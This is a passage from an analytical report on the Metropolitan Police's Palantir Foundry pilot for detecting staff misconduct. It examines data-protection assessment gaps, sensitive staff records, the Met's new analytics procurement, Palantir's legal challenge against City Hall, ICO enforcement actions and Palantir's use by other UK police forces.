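In the most serious entry, the Met wrote that the "necessity and impact on privacy" of the processing was "currently being assessed". The Met could list safeguards that it had yet to build, but it had to assess necessity before it started using the data. If the entry was still accurate on 18 December 2025, when the Met began loading staff records, the force had probably not met that requirement.

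The Met could answer that the DPIA contains some analysis of proportionality, and the law expects a controller to keep its assessment under review. Someone may also have written the entry in November and forgotten to update it. But on 31 March the DPO still doubted that the pilot needed so much data, which suggests the Met hadn't finished the work by then.

According to Colbert and Chowdhury, the Met hadn't completed an ethical review either and was still developing its criteria for accuracy, relevance and reducing bias. This makes it harder to accept Jukes's apparent claim in May that the force had tested the technology for accuracy and fairness. A force can't say that a tool is fair until it has decided what would count as unfair, such as how many more false alerts disabled officers may get than their colleagues. The Met may have settled its criteria during April, but it doesn't seem to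 have published them.

Colbert and Chowdhury also report that only "some" of the data handling met legal standards. They don't quote the question that the Met was answering, and "some" may have been one of the options on the form, so the answer may not be an admission of illegality.

The Met's long list of sensitive data included political opinions, religious beliefs, trade union membership, sex life, sexual orientation, health and criminal convictions. It's hard to see why finding roster fraud would require an officer's sexual orientation, and the Met may never have intended to analyse it. But complaints and grievances often contain free text. If an officer reports homophobic bullying, for example, the record may show that she is gay, and copying the grievance into Foundry copies that too. She might have been happy for one personnel adviser to know, but not everyone with access to the new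 system. The unfinished access controls therefore put such personal details at risk, as well as sick notes.

The Met had refused to say what the pilot's extension to 15 May cost, but Colbert and Chowdhury report that Palantir provided those two weeks "at no additional cost". This makes it a little more plausible that one of the earlier three-month terms was also free, though two weeks is much less to give away than three months.

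### The new competition

The Met restarted its search for a long-term supplier on 1 September. In the Metropolitan Police's *Unified Operational Analytics*, an official notice, it invited companies to a briefing and said that their answers would help it decide how to buy the system. By December it had not yet invited bids. The dates in D3 Tenders' *Unified Operational Analytics* (2026), a copy of the notice, are:

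| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Briefing for suppliers | 1 October 2026 |
| Written questionnaire | October 2026 |
| Next official notice | 29 January 2027 |
| Contract starts | 1 July 2027 |
| Contract ends | 30 June 2029, or up to 30 June 2032 if extended |

This timetable could give Palantir an advantage. If the pilot's extra 12 months began between City Hall's approval in late June 2026 and the award notice of 20 July, they will end between late June and late July 2027. Palantir's contract would then overlap with the new one by three weeks at most. Palantir needed more than five months from the start of its contract to produce a first usable version. A rival would have to build a replacement in three weeks or less, or the Met would have to pay Palantir for longer.

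The Met could still avoid the problem by choosing a supplier in the spring that could start early. It could also run the professional standards work without Foundry for a few months, as it did before 2026, but would be reluctant to if investigators had come to rely on the tool.

The new contract may not cover the pilot's functions. The notice is about "operational analytics" for "policing-specific use cases" and doesn't mention misconduct or staff records. The contract that City Hall refused would have taken over the pilot, so the Met may intend the same again. If the new contract does cover the pilot, a single system could hold both criminal intelligence and officers' sick leave, and the Met would need strong controls to stop a detective searching for a suspect from seeing a colleague's file. If it doesn't, the Met will need to make another purchase to continue the pilot after mid-2027.

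Under the notice, the Met may ask for "full data provenance across all processes and outputs", which the pilot lacked, according to its DPIA. This means a record of where each piece of data came from and how the system changed it. An officer who disputed an alert could use the record to trace the alert back to a wrong roster entry or a complaint that belonged to someone else.

Companies had to sign a non-disclosure agreement to attend the October briefing. *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026), the event page of the trade association techUK, lists the briefing as full and closed to the press. The Met had a decent reason for these restrictions, since it planned to describe how it works and what it wants the software to do, and criminals could use some of that information. But the Met also planned to present its example uses there, so staff couldn't find out whether those uses might involve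 their records.

### Palantir's High Court case

Palantir went to the High Court to challenge the refusal of the UOA contract. It argued that the mayor's office had wrongly considered the company's "values and ethics", according to Reuters' *Palantir says UK police contract wrongly blocked over perceived 'values'* (2026).

At a preliminary hearing in September, the court heard that officials would search the text, WhatsApp and Microsoft Teams messages of 17 people, including Sadiq Khan, and give Palantir anything relevant. Winson quotes the Mayor's Office as saying that the Greater London Authority, which the mayor runs, had agreed to this voluntarily and that it was a standard part of a court case.

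The judge was due to hear the full case in January 2027, but the two sides settled on 14 October 2026 and withdrew their allegations. Prinsley (2026), in *Sadiq Khan backs down from comments about Palantir's 'values'*, writes that Khan had agreed to admit that his office "incorrectly created the impression" that the company's values had played a part. But in the joint statement she quotes, MOPAC accepted only that reporting of a remark by Khan's spokesperson "could have" created that impression, and it denied that values had been a reason for the decision.

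Prinsley puts the cost of the settlement to taxpayers at up to £3.3m, compared with £1.96m for the pilot's extra year.

A trial could have settled whether MOPAC had considered Palantir's values and, if so, whether that was lawful. It might also have made some of the officials' messages public. It probably wouldn't have settled whether the DPIA was adequate, because MOPAC hadn't given data protection as a reason for refusing the contract, and the dispute was over a different contract from the pilot's. A judge could have ruled for either side without deciding whether the Met needed anyone's sickness record. An officer's claim about the use of their own data would test the DPIA's adequacy much more directly.

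The settlement leaves Palantir free to bid in the new competition, and MOPAC has promised to treat it like any other company. This makes it more important for the Met and MOPAC to put their requirements in writing before bids arrive. For example, they could require every bidder to provide working access logs and a tested method of deleting records. That would address two of the pilot's weaknesses without judging any company's values.

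### The regulator's action on other matters

The ICO took action against the Met several times in 2026. None of the cases below was about the pilot, and they don't show whether the ICO has looked into it.

The first concerned freedom of information. On 11 March the ICO served an enforcement notice on the Met over its handling of requests, as recorded in the ICO's *Metropolitan Police Service* (2026). The Met had complied with a similar notice served in May 2024 and improved somewhat, but the ICO found its compliance rate still unacceptable.

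For anyone following the pilot, a freedom of information request is the obvious way to ask for a newer version of the DPIA. The Met must normally reply within 20 working days. If it takes much longer, City Hall might approve the next contract before the requester sees the document.

The second case was about personal data. By August the ICO had given the Met a reprimand, which is a formal criticism, and another enforcement notice. Sims describes the two incidents behind them in *Metropolitan Police Service issued with Enforcement Notice by ICO*. In one, an officer served unredacted documents on the defendant in a stalking case. The documents contained the victim's new address and phone number, which she had changed for her safety, and the defendant then contacted her.

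In the other, an officer emailed people who had been targeted on WhatsApp by someone seeking compromising information. The officer put all their addresses in the "To" field, so 18 people linked to Parliament could see who the others were. The officer hadn't completed data protection training for more than four years, and their manager hadn't for almost as long.

The ICO found that these weren't isolated mistakes. Few staff had completed the Met's mandatory training on managing information, and the force didn't properly monitor completion. The notice requires improvements in training, monitoring and governance, some within three months and the rest within 12.

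The ICO found a breach of section 40 of the Data Protection Act 2018, the security rule for law enforcement data. The pilot probably falls mostly under the UK GDPR instead, so the findings can't simply be applied to it. Foundry might even have prevented a mistake like the email, if staff could look at records in one controlled system instead of sending them.

But the findings give reason to doubt any safeguard that depends on staff following instructions, including the training for Foundry's users that the DPO recommended in March. If officers across the force were missing mandatory training, the Met would need to check that Foundry's users had done theirs, perhaps by refusing them an account until they had.

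In October the regulator acted again, over the privacy failings linked to the crime-reporting platform Auror.

### What outsiders can find out

The committee called the December hearing to examine AI in frontline policing, according to the London Assembly's *The future of policing with AI* (2026), so the pilot on the Met's own staff was only part of the discussion. Liberty's Anna Cardoso told members that freedom of information requests and other current methods weren't revealing enough about how police use AI.

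Colbert and Chowdhury's investigation supports her. Lancashire Police first refused to answer a request about Palantir, then confirmed an £860,420 contract for Foundry. Cambridgeshire Police said that it was "aware" of pilot work in neighbouring forces. It disclosed its own two-month pilot only after the journalists found a payment of £11,998 in its spending records. The pilot was small, and perhaps whoever wrote the first answer didn't know about it, but that answer would have misled anyone without the spending records.

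Cardoso said few forces were using the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, under which a public body publishes a record of each tool on the government's website. The record has a short summary for the public and a longer section for specialists. The longer section covers who is responsible for the tool, what alternatives the body considered, what data the tool uses, how people review its results and how someone can appeal. It also covers risks and any impact assessments.

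A full entry for the pilot would therefore answer several of the questions the Met refused to discuss with Computer Weekly. It would probably be most useful to officers, who could learn how to challenge an alert. It wouldn't have to reveal the pilot's thresholds, because bodies may leave out details that would endanger security or help people cheat the system.

The Met might argue that the pilot doesn't need an entry because the standard is aimed at tools that influence decisions affecting the public or deal with the public directly, while the pilot is about employees. This isn't very convincing, since the Met's data includes complaints from the public and its decisions determine who stays in a police force. The Met could also publish an entry voluntarily.

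Jaffer cites research by the Police Foundation, a think tank, which found that about eight in ten Londoners supported the police adopting new technology. When the foundation asked about police use of AI in general, 40% were opposed and 33% in favour. Neither question was about using AI on police officers. Some people who dislike police AI might make an exception for catching corrupt officers, so the results are weak evidence about support for the pilot.

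Committee members also asked Mosley about a 22-point manifesto by Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, which describes some cultures as "dysfunctional and regressive". Mosley said it expressed one person's political views and had no material effect on the software's design. Benali Hamdache, a Green member, was not reassured and said the manifesto would damage trust. Both could be right. The Met chooses which records go into Foundry and what triggers an alert, and those choices probably matter far more to officers than Karp's opinions do. But officers who can't see the rules have to trust the Met and its supplier, and the manifesto makes that harder.

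### Palantir in other police forces

The Met wasn't the first force to use Foundry. Colbert and Chowdhury found that six forces had processed data with Palantir's software and spent £7.8m since 2023. Bedfordshire Police, which had strongly recommended the company to the Met, disclosed a contract worth £750,000, but its spending records showed payments of at least £2.9m. The £750,000 may have covered only one stage of the work. Either way, a force should expect to pay more in total than the price of its first contract.

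Bedfordshire has been working with Hertfordshire to develop Nectar, a data-sharing network. According to the project's DPIA, Nectar fills applications built on Foundry with records from platforms such as Athena, which nine forces share. Nectar may not receive all nine forces' records. Bedfordshire and Hertfordshire said they were processing their own data and that of "some collaborated teams".

Colbert and Chowdhury report that Bedfordshire Police accepted a "medium risk" that the system would process data for purposes that were neither proportionate nor necessary. They attribute this to internal memos seen by Computer Weekly, not to the DPIA. It isn't clear whether the force rated the risk before or after its safeguards. If it was after, a "medium" rating would normally have allowed the force to go ahead without consulting the ICO.

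The Met's DPO raised a similar concern about too much data, but the two projects affect people differently. The Met's employees chose to work for the police, know that their employer keeps records on them, and have staff associations to argue for them. A crime system such as Athena is likely to include victims and witnesses as well as suspects. A woman who reports domestic abuse may not know that her report is in Foundry, and she has no staff association to represent her. A mistake could also lead to an arrest or to police missing a warning that she is in danger.

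In another way, the Met's data is more intrusive. The police may have only one record about a witness, from a single incident, whereas the Met has years of information about an officer, including shifts, illnesses and complaints, and can use it to discipline or dismiss that officer. The Bedfordshire project's experience with crime records therefore can't show whether it is fair to use Foundry to look for misconduct among staff.

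Bedfordshire said that officers seconded from other forces may use Nectar through "role-based access control", which limits what each person can see according to their job. The Met had only partly implemented this safeguard. It works only if the force defines roles narrowly and removes people's access when they change jobs.

Five other forces, all in the East Midlands, are ending their involvement with Palantir because the regional unit that ran their pilot decided not to continue, Amin (2026) reported in *Revealed* in September. In a headline, City AM attributed the withdrawal to funding. It also said that a pilot in the east of England was continuing. If money was the reason, the decision isn't evidence that the software was unsafe or didn't work, but it does suggest that the benefits weren't clear enough for the unit to prioritise the project over other spending.

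The Met could learn from both groups before it chooses a supplier. The East Midlands forces will find out how long it takes to get their data out of Foundry and confirm that Palantir has deleted its copies, which the Met has never had to do. Bedfordshire can tell the Met how the cost changes after the first contract.

Police leaders plan a national project to let about 50 law enforcement agencies share intelligence and digital evidence, at an expected cost of £75m to £250m over five years. Colbert and Chowdhury report that the planning documents name Foundry as one possible system. Palantir is also helping to develop tools that would use AI to analyse data from mobile phones, according to Computer Weekly's *Inside police plans to share intelligence and crime data across the UK* (2026). If Foundry were chosen for the national project, the Met would have a practical reason to keep it even if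 a rival made a better offer.
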